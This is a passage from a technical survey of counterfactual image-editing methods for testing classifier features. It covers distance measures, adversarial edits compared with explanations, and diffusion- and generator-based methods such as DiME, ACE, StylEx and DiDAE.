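Suppose each image has a left bar and a right bar that don't overlap. Across the data, the brightness of each bar has variance 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The feature is the brightness of the left bar, so w = (1, 0), and the edit should raise it by t = 1.

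With the Euclidean distance, the edit is (1, 0), which brightens the left bar and leaves the right bar unchanged. If M is the covariance matrix of the data, with 1s on its diagonal and 0.8s off it, then Mw = (1, 0.8) and wᵀMw = 1, so the closest edit is (1, 0.8). Brightening the left bar alone would produce a mismatch that is rare in the data, so under the distance based on M, the edit (1, 0) has length 1.67, while (1, 0.8) has length 1.

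Suppose the model's output is the right bar's brightness. The edit (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged, and the experimenter correctly concludes that the left bar has no effect. The edit (1, 0.8) raises the output by 0.8, and an experimenter who attributes this to the left bar has a false positive. The same edit can give a false negative if the output is instead the left bar's brightness minus 1.25 times the right bar's, because the output stays the same even though the left bar affects it.

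The 0.8 is the slope from a regression of the right bar's brightness on the left bar's. When M is the data's covariance matrix, vᵀMw is the covariance of the two variables and wᵀMw is the variance of the feature, so their ratio is the regression slope. Similarly, the covariance-weighted edit changes the output of any linear model by t times the slope from a regression of the output on the feature. The experimenter could have calculated that slope from the original images without editing anything, so in this case the edit test adds no evidence beyond the correlation it was supposed to check.

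The edit that minimizes Euclidean distance can have side effects too. It changes v·x by t(v·w)/(w·w), which is zero in this example because the two bars share no pixels. The search can also hold the right bar fixed, but only if somebody has thought to measure it.

Few real features are linear, and a covariance matrix describes photographs poorly. Still, any distance that favours typical images is liable to produce edits that also change properties correlated with the feature in the data.

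### Distances between latent codes

Many searches use a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images. They change an image's latent code, the list of numbers from which the generator makes it, rather than editing the pixels directly. The simplest distance between two images is then the straight-line distance between their codes.

For a linear generator, measuring distance between codes gives the same edit as the covariance-weighted distance. Suppose the generator computes x = Jz from a code z whose entries are independent with variance 1. Its images have covariance JJᵀ, and the closest code produces the edit above with M = JJᵀ. A linear generator that had learned the two bars correctly would give the edit (1, 0.8). For a nonlinear generator, the result holds approximately for small edits, with J as the matrix of rates at which the pixels change with the code.

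*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about gradient descent. Taking a small step in the latent space and then running the generator is equivalent, up to an error of the order of the step size squared, to taking a gradient step along the set of realistic data, with distances determined by the generator. Steps are smaller in directions along which the data hardly vary. The paper applies this to protein design, where the method is meant to keep to the data's structure, but doing so can be a drawback when testing a single feature.

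Latent codes are also somewhat arbitrary. Two generators can produce the same images equally often from different codes, so a search for the closest code may return a different image for each generator. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by measuring a small latent step u by how much it changes the image. They use a pull-back metric, in which the squared length of the step is uᵀJᵀJu, where J is the generator's Jacobian. This equals the squared L2 change in the pixels. They also warn that ordinary gradient steps in the latent space can reach codes unlike any used to train the generator, which produce unrealistic images.

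With the linear two-bar generator, the pull-back of the pixel distance gives the edit (1, 0) again, because the generator can produce mismatched bars. The correlation therefore came from measuring distance between codes, not from using a generator. If the generator could only produce matching bars, the correlation would return under any distance. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) lists the distance and the realism requirement as separate design choices.

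### Shortest paths through realistic images

For a larger edit, one can add up the lengths of many small steps. The distance between two images is then the length of the shortest path between them that passes only through images the generator can make. This path is a geodesic, like the shortest route over the Earth's surface. Chou and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among researchers. Some prefer the altered input with the smallest Euclidean distance, while others prefer one that is further away but can be reached by a feasible path.

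Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure each step by how much it changes the activations of a robust network, meaning one with training against adversarial edits. They take activations hₖ from five stages of a robust ResNet-50 and divide the squared change at each stage by its number of activations Nₖ, so that no stage dominates through size alone. For a path of images x₀, …, x_T, they minimise the energy

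E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (T/Nₖ) ‖hₖ(xᵢ₊₁) − hₖ(xᵢ)‖².

A path has low energy if it is short and its steps are of similar length.

The search has two stages. To turn a cat into a dog, it first encodes the cat and a real picture of a dog, connects their codes with a straight line, and adjusts the points in between to minimise the energy E. In the second stage, the dog end can move too, and the search minimises E plus λ times a penalty for not being classified as a dog. Every 50 steps, it multiplies λ by 5, finds the points on the path that the classifier labels "dog", and makes the one nearest the cat the new end of the path. This gradually moves the dog end closer to the original cat.

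As in the search by Wachter and colleagues, a constant λ works badly. With λ fixed at 0.0001, the final image was very close to the original but kept the target class only 37% of the time. With λ fixed at 4, it kept the class 87% of the time, but the LPIPS distance was ten times as large. Increasing λ on a schedule raised the rate to 95%, at less than half the distance measured with λ fixed at 4. The choice of starting dog made only a modest difference. Results from 15 different dogs differed about a fifth as much as random pairs of dog pictures.

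Zaher and colleagues compared their method with four other latent-space searches on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. REVISE penalises the pixel distance, and VSGD uses no distance at all. RSGD is the method of Pegios and colleagues with pixel distances, and RSGD-C replaces the pixels with features from the classifier under test. These are the results for animal faces:

| Search | L2 distance | Distance in an ordinary network | Distance in a robust network | Decisions flipped | Margin towards target class |
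|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 98% | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 92% | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 96% | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 94% | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesic | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 95% | 0.74 |

REVISE made the smallest edits measured by L2 distance, but measured in the robust network, its edits were almost nine times as large as the geodesic search's. The margin in the last column compares the edited image with its 16 nearest training images from the target class and its 16 nearest from other classes. A positive value means the target class is closer. REVISE flipped 98% of the decisions, but its edited images were still closer to the other classes on average.

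Zaher and colleagues conclude that the competing searches often produce adversarial images, which change the classifier's output without showing the features of the new class. REVISE and VSGD tend to leave the set of realistic images, while the RSGD searches can find adversarial images within it. LPIPS did not reliably separate good edits from bad ones. It gave a smaller distance from the originals for the RSGD edits (0.61) than for the REVISE edits (0.85), while a robust version of LPIPS gave nearly equal distances (0.68 for RSGD and 0.67 for REVISE).

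Some of the gap in robust distance is expected, because the geodesic search minimises the same kind of distance. Zaher and colleagues used a different robust network for scoring, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also list a lower margin, 0.42, for the same default method in another experiment, though this is still far above the rivals' best. The smaller distance in an ordinary network is more independent evidence for the method.

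It is less clear why the method avoids adversarial images. Zaher and colleagues attribute this to the robust distance, which they say heavily penalizes adversarial changes. But the distance penalizes changes in the robust network's activations, so an edit that hardly affects them gets a small penalty even if it fools the classifier under test. Much of the reason may be that the method starts from a real image of the target class, a starting point they call critical. They also acknowledge that the network is robust only to limited changes in images like those it trained on, so the distance may not be meaningful for larger changes or other kinds of images.

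The animal edits mostly changed ears, muzzle, fur and face shape together, while keeping the pose and lighting. Such edits are suitable for explaining the difference between "cat" and "dog", but testing a single feature is harder. Someone testing whether the model responds to ears would set the target for an ear detector instead, but the distance measure would still allow the fur to change.

### Reporting and changing the distance

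A report of an edit test should define the distance measure in enough detail for someone else to compute it. For a perceptual distance, this includes the network, the layers and their weights. The report should also give the size of the edit, preferably next to the typical distance between two images in the collection, as Kelly and colleagues do. An L2 distance of 12 means little to most readers on its own, and it is not directly comparable to an L1 distance of 400.

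The experimenter should then repeat the test with another distance. If the output depends on the image only through the feature, all edits that give the feature the same value produce the same output, regardless of the distance used to choose them. In the two-bar example, (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged and (1, 0.8) raises it. Both edits brighten the left bar equally, so the difference must come from something else, and comparing the two edited images suggests that it comes from the right bar.

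Agreement between distance measures is weaker evidence because their edits can share a side effect. For example, the edits that minimize L1 and L2 may both darken an image while adding a bar to it. Pairing a pixel distance with a distance between latent codes is more informative, because the pixel distance doesn't account for correlations in the data and the latent distance tends to.

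## Adversarial edits and the restriction to realistic images

Attackers of neural networks run the same search as the manipulator function. An adversarial edit is a small, usually imperceptible change to the pixels that alters a network's reading without changing what a person sees. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) formulates both the attack and the search for an explanation as finding the closest image to which the classifier gives a chosen label. If a feature reading replaces the classifier, this becomes Chalupka's definition, which allows the search to return an image in which the detector registers a bar that nobody can see.

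For photographs and ordinary networks, the closest edit is usually invisible. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is made up of 150,528 numbers. If a reading w·x gives each number a weight of size 0.001, the closest edit under L2 that raises the reading by 1 shifts each number by 0.0066, less than two of the 256 brightness levels. This edit has length 2.6. An edit confined to a 50-by-50 patch, where a visible object might go, would have to shift 7,500 numbers by 0.13 each to get the same rise, and its length would be 11.5, more than four times as long.

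Networks are not linear, but *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a reason that doesn't depend on linearity. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. An image that is close to the original but gets another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and a network's labels are unreliable on such images. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance measure would help. L1.5 edits and perceptual geodesics suggest that it would, although both also relied on a robust network.

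### Do adversarial edits differ from explanations?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial edit a counterfactual by a different name, but said that attackers use distance measures that spread the change over many pixels, and that the resulting images could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift reject both points. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel could give most images at least one wrong label. Those edits are sparse and visible but still explain nothing. Other researchers printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the labels were still wrong, so such images can occur in reality.

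Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial edits in what their variables mean. Someone refused a loan understands "income", but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They suggest stating explanations in terms of hidden units instead of pixels. For example, a network would have labelled a building "car" if the activation of its hubcap unit had been 0.87 rather than 0.32.

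A search over pixels can raise the hubcap unit to 0.87 without drawing a hubcap, so a meaningful name doesn't solve the problem for an edit test. Attacks are also possible when the variables are meaningful. Freiesleben points to adversarial loan applications that change only entries experts consider irrelevant. In his own example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

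Freiesleben distinguishes the two by error, since an adversarial edit has to make the network wrong, while a counterfactual can be classified rightly or wrongly. A classifier that is always right has no adversarial edits, but the search can still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which is that a counterfactual must be the closest image with the new label, while an attacker can use any image that is close enough. An example that is not the closest can mislead. If the closest successful loan application changes only the income, and a slightly more distant one changes the gender too, an applicant who sees only the second may conclude that gender mattered.

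The perfect classifier shows that the two concepts differ, but it is less helpful for running a search, which has no access to the true labels. The criterion also handles shortcuts oddly. If adding the copyright tag to a photograph of a car makes the horse classifier label it "horse", the change is small and the label is wrong, so the edit is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. Yet this is exactly what an edit test should find, and Freiesleben accepts that misclassified counterfactuals are useful for finding bugs. Somebody does have to check the feature detector's reading against the picture, because a mistake by the detector spoils the edit, whereas a mistake by the model under test is a result.

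Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. If the score f is linear near x with slope w, and λ is the weight on the squared distance, the search by Wachter and colleagues returns

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ),

where s is the target score. Set s to 0, the score at the decision boundary, and let λ shrink towards zero. The edit becomes −f(x)w/‖w‖², which is one step of an attack called DeepFool. Pawelczyk and colleagues also show that a generator-based search for explanations has the same objective as a generator-based attack if both use the same generator and hold no variables fixed.

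Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran both kinds of algorithm on census and criminal-justice records, and ranked the variables by how much each algorithm changed them. Within the gradient-based family and within the generator-based family, the rank correlations between explanations and attacks were between 0.90 and 1.00. Across families they fell as low as 0.63. None of the data were images. More importantly, even if two algorithms return the same point, the label there may be right or wrong. An attack on the perfect classifier would return the same 9 as a search for an explanation, and "9" would be correct. Pawelczyk and colleagues are right that the two kinds of search are similar, but Freiesleben is right that the result is an adversarial example only if its label is wrong.

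### The two errors

An edit test involves two networks, the detector and the model, and an adversarial edit can lead to a wrong conclusion in either direction. Let s be the pattern of pixels that makes up a bar, and let n be a faint pattern spread over the rest of the image, with n·n nine times s·s. Suppose the detector's weights are w = s + n. The smallest edit under L2 that raises the detector's reading by 1 is w/(w·w), and only a tenth of that rise comes from the bar. We then show the edited image to two different models.

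| Model under test | Change in output if someone really adds the bar | Change in output after the closest-image edit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| responds only to the bar (output s·x) | 1 | 0.1 | false negative |
| responds only to the faint pattern (output n·x) | 0 | 0.9 | false positive |

In the first row, the edit fools the detector but not the model, so the experimenter concludes that the bar hardly matters. In the second row, the same pattern fools both, so the experimenter credits the bar with an effect it doesn't have.

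Which error is more likely depends on how much the two networks have in common. Freiesleben describes attackers who build an edit on a substitute network and use it to fool another network trained for the same task. Edits that go well past the decision boundary transfer better. Researchers disagree about why adversarial edits exist, but Ilyas and colleagues propose that the faint patterns are real regularities in the training images that predict the label but that people don't notice. If they are right, a detector and a model trained on the same photographs will tend to pick up the same patterns, and false positives should be common. Training the detector on other photographs reduces this risk, but it may turn some false positives into false negatives, since the detector is no harder to fool than before.

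Someone looking at the edited image will notice if the edit added no visible bar, but will miss the faint pattern if the edit added both that and a visible bar.

When the feature is a unit inside the model, or a dictionary direction, the detector is part of the model, so any edit that raises the unit's activation also changes the input to later layers. The experimenter learns that the unit affects the output, but not whether hubcaps do.

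### Robust networks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial edits during training and teach the network to label them correctly. In the example above, adversarial training shrinks n. If n·n drops to a ninth of s·s, the bar accounts for 90% of the rise in the reading. The edit then changes the first model's output by 0.9 and the second model's by 0.1, close to the correct values of 1 and 0.

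Attacks on robust networks produce changes that people can see. But Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, point out that robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which matters a great deal in medicine, and that people also need to examine models that are not robust. A retrained model may have different shortcuts from the original. These objections are weaker for a feature test than for a search that targets the decision, because only the feature detector has to be robust and the model under test can stay unchanged.

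*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a compromise called DVCE for searches that target the decision. It keeps the original classifier and uses a robust one as a guide. At each step, if the angle between the two classifiers' gradients exceeds a limit, DVCE moves the original classifier's gradient to the nearest direction within the limit. For example, if the limit is 30 degrees and the gradients are perpendicular, the new direction combines 0.87 of the robust gradient with 0.5 of the original one.

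*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) notes that when the gradients differ strongly, the edit mostly follows the robust classifier. The robust classifier therefore has the most influence where the tested model may be relying on something unusual. A successful edit still has to change the tested model's answer, so it provides some evidence about that model, but the robust classifier largely determines what gets changed.

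### Searching with a diffusion model

The other main remedy is to search only among images that a generator can produce. Most of the methods below target a classifier's decision. To test a feature, the experimenter would replace the classifier with the feature detector, and the generator would make the detector harder to fool.

A diffusion model is a generator that learns to remove noise. The noisy version of an image x at step t is

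z_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network learns to go back from z_t to the slightly cleaner z_{t−1}. To edit an image, one adds noise part of the way and then removes it step by step, pushing towards the target at each step. The noise destroys detail, and the network replaces it with detail like that in its training images.

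*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first paper to use this to explain classifiers. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. At every step, the paper's method, DiME, therefore runs all the remaining denoising to get a clean image. It then computes the gradient of a loss that combines the classifier's error on the clean image with the perceptual difference from the original, and applies a rescaled version of that gradient to the noisy image. Starting from step 60, this takes about 1,800 passes through the denoising network. On CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face photographs, DiME's edits to smiles had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, an earlier generator-based method.

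A year later the same researchers published ACE, which starts from an ordinary adversarial attack and puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter F adds a little noise to the image (5 steps out of 50 for faces) and removes it again. The attack then minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x),

where L is the classification loss, x the original image, x′ the edited one and y′ the target class. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the filter as removing high-frequency artefacts and anything unlike the training images. A faint pattern no longer reaches the classifier, so the attack has to make changes that survive denoising, such as an open mouth. The filter may also alter things that have nothing to do with the target, for instance the hair when the target is a smile. In a second stage, ACE marks the regions that changed most, restores the original everywhere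 else, and repaints the marked regions so that they fit their surroundings.

ACE's edits to smiles scored 1.27. However, Jeanneret and colleagues warn that this score favours edits that leave most pixels unchanged. They propose dividing the set of photographs into two halves and comparing edits of one half with originals from the other. On that measure ACE scored 3.97 and DiME 4.89, a much smaller gap than on the first score.

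Jeanneret and colleagues describe the filter as making the classifier robust without changing its weights, but the attack is on the filter and the classifier combined. If a medical classifier relied on the noise of a particular scanner, the filter would remove that noise and ACE would have to change something else. The filter prevents false positives from faint patterns, but it can also hide a classifier's real reliance on them.

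### LeapFactual, MaskDiME and FiRe

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching instead of the classifier's gradient. Flow matching trains a network to output a velocity at every point in a latent space. For a random noise point z₀ and the code z₁ of an image from class c, the network is given c and trained to output z₁ − z₀ at points on the line between them. Following the velocities forwards turns noise into a code for class c, and following them backwards from an image's code removes the class information but keeps the rest, such as handwriting style.

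To turn a 9 into a 7, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the label 9 and forwards with the label 7. It does this in small steps that blend the two classes, until the classifier's prediction changes. Because the method needs only the classifier's predictions, a group of people could serve as the classifier. On handwritten digits, LeapFactual's edits reached the target class 98.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in latent space and 94.2% for a generator that takes the class as an input.

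An optional second stage continues editing the image after the classifier's prediction has changed, because an image that has only just crossed the boundary may not look like the new class. Cao and colleagues tested this on photographs of galaxies. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. When they added edited images to its training data, labelled with their target classes, accuracy fell to 79.7% if the edits had stopped at the boundary and rose to 82.4% if they had continued past it. This suggests that many of the edits at the boundary had the wrong label, which supports Freiesleben's explanation.

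In a feature test, continuing past the detector's boundary makes the image more likely to contain a complete bar, but the edit is then no longer the smallest one. On the digits, the second stage increased the average change in area from 17% to 23%, although Cao and colleagues say it doesn't compromise similarity.

*MaskDiME* and *FiRe* kept the classifier's gradient and made the search faster and more local. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a single estimate of the clean image, made by subtracting the noise that the network predicts and then rescaling. This change alone cut the share of flipped decisions from 97% to 55%. Pushing eight times harder towards the target raised the share to 100% but left visible artefacts. *MaskDiME* solves this by allowing changes only where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5% of pixels for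 a smile) and choosing those pixels again at each step. A second mask, covering half as many pixels, controls what changes in the clean image.

MaskDiME is over 30 times faster than DiME, flips every decision on the smile task, and lowers the Fréchet distance from 3.17 to 0.71. The split version of the score is fairer because MaskDiME leaves most of each image unchanged, and that score falls from 4.89 to 3.29. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are noisy for classifiers with many classes, and that the lack of annotations for correct edits makes the results hard to validate causally.

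Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FiRe* that working through many noise levels is a problem because changes spread across the picture when there is a lot of noise, and the image can't change enough when there is little. FiRe mixes the image with noise once, at a ratio of 60 to 40, and adjusts this noisy image up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a second network predicts the clean image in one step. Once the search selects a region, that region stays open to change, so later steps can finish an edit such as adding a smile. The search stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 85%.

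FiRe is about three times faster than MaskDiME and needs an eighth of the computation. Its images are hardly more realistic by the Fréchet distance (0.69), but the average number of other facial attributes that change along with the smile falls from 2.78 to 1.71. A trained network counts these changes, and Jeanneret and colleagues warned in the DiME paper that such counts give false reassurance, because attributes are correlated in the photographs the network was trained on.

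The early stop matters when the test requires the closest image. On higher-resolution faces, switching it off raised the number of changed attributes from 1.22 to 1.42 and the Fréchet distance from 1.98 to 3.47. But FiRe returns the first sufficient image on one search path, so a closer one may exist elsewhere. It also requires a new generator for each collection of images, and training one took 8.5 to 20 hours on four graphics processors.

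### The generator's habits

Kelly and colleagues object to all generator-based searches because they use one black box to explain another. A difference between an edited brain scan and the original may come from the classifier, the generator's training, or an accident of the optimisation. In a feature test, a generator trained on few images with copyright tags will probably not draw one, so the search may miss the horse classifier's shortcut. A search without a generator found the watermark on Granny Smith apples. A generator may also add whatever usually accompanies the feature, as the latent distance did with the two bars.

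Kelly and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images before and after editing. Images edited by the generative adversarial network were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that the network made nearly the same change to all of them. A diffusion model also made the skin-lesion images more alike, but it made the brain scans less alike. Kelly and colleagues concede that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed, since edits that add a single cue would resemble each other. Their own edits changed the same classifiers' decisions without this loss of variety, so the edits did not have to be uniform.

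Their alternative begins with scans that the classifier has labelled as showing a tumour. A tool called ReX divides each scan into four parts, covers different combinations of them, and records which combinations keep the label. It then subdivides the parts that matter, and repeats the process from other random divisions. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels, then selects a minimal set that keeps the label "tumour" when everything else is covered and changes the label when removed from the scan. The method then edits a scan that the classifier has labelled tumour-free.

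1. Find the closest scan with the label "tumour", by L2 distance.
2. List the brightness values of the pixels that ReX selected in that scan.
3. Place a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the tumour-free scan.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Repeat with larger steps until the label changes. If the edit reaches the distance limit first, start again with a larger rectangle.
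6. Smooth the outline of the changed area.

This method did best under strict distance limits. A cruder version, which pasted the selected pixels directly from the other image, did better on skin lesions when the limits were loose, but it could replace the entire lesion.

The method can only use brightness values that occur in the reference scans, so a poor collection limits the edits. ReX also identifies which pixels matter by covering parts of a scan with black rectangles, and the classifier's response to a partly covered scan may not reflect how it classifies a whole one.

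The list in step 2 keeps the brightness of a tumour but loses its shape, so the edited area may be a pale smudge that no radiologist would call a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because reporting disease after a harmless change is a fault that an audit should expose. This is a good reason to use the method on the model under test, but the method is a poor way to add a named feature such as "tumour". A detector that reports a tumour in the smudge is wrong, and the experimenter again faces the two errors above.

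Researchers who use a generator can measure part of its influence by running it without a target. If merely encoding and reconstructing an image changes the model's output, the reconstruction is a better baseline than the original. Cao and colleagues similarly compare their edited digits with reconstructions. This control misses any change the generator makes only when the search moves the feature.

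## Editing one learned feature through an image generator

The experimenter can also set a feature directly instead of searching for an image. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the experimenter changes one number to a target value, and a generator produces an image from the new list. Whether the edit is usable depends on what that number represents and on whether the generator makes the requested change and little else.

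### Training the generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, an early system of this kind. It uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. To generate an image, StyleGAN2 computes many style coordinates, and a single coordinate often controls one recognisable attribute, such as how far a mouth is open.

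A standard generator may never learn to draw what the classifier responds to. When Lang and colleagues trained one on retinal photographs without the classifier, all its images came out as healthy eyes. StylEx therefore brings the classifier C into the training. An encoder turns an image x into a code, and the generator draws a copy x′ from this code and the classifier's output C(x). The loss is

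L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)).

The first two terms keep the images realistic and the generator well behaved, and L_rec penalises differences between the copy and the original. The last term penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the two images. Leaving out a lesion of a few pixels hardly changes L_rec, but it increases the last term if the classifier's output depends on the lesion.

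A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates for a target class, starting from images that the classifier puts in some other class.

1. Move each coordinate up and down in every image, and record the change in the classifier's score for the target class.
2. Average the changes over the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
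4. Set aside the images on which this coordinate had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Lang and colleagues compared AttFind with an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes. They changed up to ten selected coordinates in each of 1,000 images and counted how many decisions flipped.

| Classifier | Selected by difference between classes, standard generator | Selected by effect, standard generator | Selected by effect, generator trained with the classifier |
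|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 17% | 93% | 94% |
| Perceived gender | 14% | 83% | 83% |
| Cat or dog | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| Species of wild cat | 12% | 19% | 67% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 15% | 58% | 91% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two columns of results differ only in how the coordinates were selected. AttFind has an advantage because it selects for the quantity being measured, but the gap for faces is still large. The coordinates that differed most between young and old faces mostly failed to change the classifier's decision about age. Training the generator with the classifier helped most with leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 coordinates to flip 94% of the decisions.

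After seeing two examples of a coordinate's effect, people correctly identified a third example 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Everyone who described the top coordinate for perceived age used the word "glasses". A replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, supported the main claims with 54 participants and smaller images, and found that the images became less realistic as more coordinates changed.

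StylEx has two drawbacks for a feature test. It needs a new generator for every classifier, and its loss doesn't rule out faint patterns, because any pixels that give the classifier the right output satisfy the last term.

### A frozen encoder and a dictionary

Bender and colleagues train the generator without any classifier, so one generator can be used with many classifiers. Their system, the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE), begins with a foundation model, a large pretrained network that other systems build on. For ordinary photographs this is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a representation z of 768 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to generate images from these representations. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so an edit to z changes something CLIP itself computes rather than a code invented for the generator.

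The individual numbers in z rarely mean anything by themselves. DiDAE therefore uses a dictionary of directions, each of length 1. The coefficient c of a direction v measures how much of that direction the image contains, and serves as the feature reading. To change it to c′, DiDAE computes

z′ = z + (c′ − c)v.

The dictionary can come from any of three methods:

- **Orthogonal Procrustes** needs images with labels for attributes such as blond hair. It finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. If Z holds the representations (minus their mean), S holds the labels, and ZᵀS has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the directions are the columns of UVᵀ.
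- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** of Z itself needs no labels. It returns the direction along which the representations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.
- **A sparse autoencoder** needs no labels either. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each representation from only a few directions at a time, out of a dictionary that can have far more directions than z has numbers. These directions need not be perpendicular.

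The choice between Procrustes and SVD changes how edits affect the two bars whose brightness has a correlation of 0.8. Suppose z consists of the two brightness values. Procrustes, given labels for both, returns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an edit to the left bar leaves the right one unchanged. SVD returns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) because the bars mostly vary together, so an edit along its first direction brightens both. Bender and colleagues found that, in simple images of a square on a plain background, SVD similarly mixed up horizontal and vertical position, although it separated the square's brightness from the background's.

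Sparse autoencoders suit images in which only a few of many possible features occur at once. Bender and colleagues made images that each showed about four of 1,000 three-digit numbers, and an encoder that represented each image in 512 dimensions. In their examples, switching off one coefficient removes one number and leaves its neighbours intact. But they kept an example only if re-encoding confirmed that only the chosen coefficient had switched off, so we can't tell from the examples how often edits are this precise.

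Editing only one feature is also harder when feature directions aren't perpendicular. If two directions have a dot product of 0.5, moving z one unit along either also moves it half a unit along the other. DiDAE's calculation leaves the other direction's coefficient unchanged, but the sparse autoencoder may return a different value for it when applied to z′.

### How far to move the coefficient

Bender and colleagues found that any fixed rule, such as setting the coefficient to zero or reversing its sign, is too weak for some images and too strong for others. DiDAE instead records the smallest and largest value of each coefficient in a set of validation images. It moves the coefficient to the largest value to increase a feature and to the smallest to decrease it.

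With a perpendicular dictionary, z′ is the closest representation with coefficient c′ by Euclidean distance. The edit is still not minimal, because c′ is the most extreme value observed in the data. Suppose a linear classifier's score for an image is −1, the decision boundary is at 0, and each unit along v raises the score by 0.5. An edit of 2 units would reach the boundary. If the coefficient is 0.4 and the largest observed value is 3.4, DiDAE moves it by 3 units, 50% farther than necessary. As with latent codes, the closest representation may not produce the closest image.

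In return, DiDAE needs no search or gradients, so it is up to 2,000 times faster than methods that optimise each image. A large edit is also easier to see, and it is more likely to flip the model's prediction even if the generator draws only part of the requested change.

A larger edit can also cause more side effects. Bender and colleagues point out that keeping one coefficient within its observed range doesn't guarantee a realistic combination of coefficients. A single unusual validation image can set the limit of that range, and adding more images can only widen the range, so features with a few extreme values get larger edits than others. A flip at the edge of the range shows that the feature can change the decision, but perhaps only at values that almost never occur. Generating several images with coefficients between c and c′ would show where the output changes.

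Sometimes even moving one coefficient to the edge doesn't flip the prediction. In a task that separated crocodiles from lizards, Bender and colleagues lowered one coefficient and raised another in the same edit, which in some images replaced rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard. A flip then shows the effect of the combined edit, but not which of the two changes mattered.

### Drawing the edited image

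A diffusion model draws from noise, so DiDAE has to find noise that reproduces the particular image being edited. One way, called DDIM inversion, is to run the denoising process backwards, but small errors at each step blur fine detail. For their quantitative results, Bender and colleagues use edit-friendly DDPM inversion:

1. Make a separate noisy copy of the original at every noise level.
2. For each pair of neighbouring levels, calculate what the denoiser would have to add to get from the noisier copy to the cleaner one, given the original z.
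3. Run the denoising process again with these stored additions, but with z′ in place of z.

If z′ equals z, this returns the original image. Otherwise the stored noise is supposed to preserve pose, layout and texture while z′ supplies the change, but this separation isn't guaranteed. When the noise preserves nearly everything, changing z has little effect on the image. For ImageNet photographs, Bender and colleagues also use a guidance setting that amplifies the difference z′ makes, which makes the edit less minimal.

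For those photographs, the diffusion model produces a 16-by-16 grid of CLIP's representations of small patches, and another network turns the grid into an image. The inversion recovers the grid exactly, but the resulting pixels may still differ from the original's. DiDAE uses the original photograph as its baseline rather than the unedited reconstruction, so reconstruction alone could cause some of the flips.

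### Checking the flip and the feature

DiDAE can also rank the directions in a dictionary by how much each matters to a classifier. It first uses lasso regression to approximate the classifier's output as a weighted sum of the coefficients, most of which get a weight of zero. Directions with nonzero weights become candidates, and each candidate edit then has to pass three tests.

1. The approximation must predict that moving the coefficient to the edge of its range will change the decision. This is a latent flip.
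2. The generator draws the image, and the real classifier must change its decision.
3. The encoder processes the new image, and the intended coefficient must have moved in the requested direction.

An edit that passes all three is a verified flip, and DiDAE ranks the directions by their number of verified flips.

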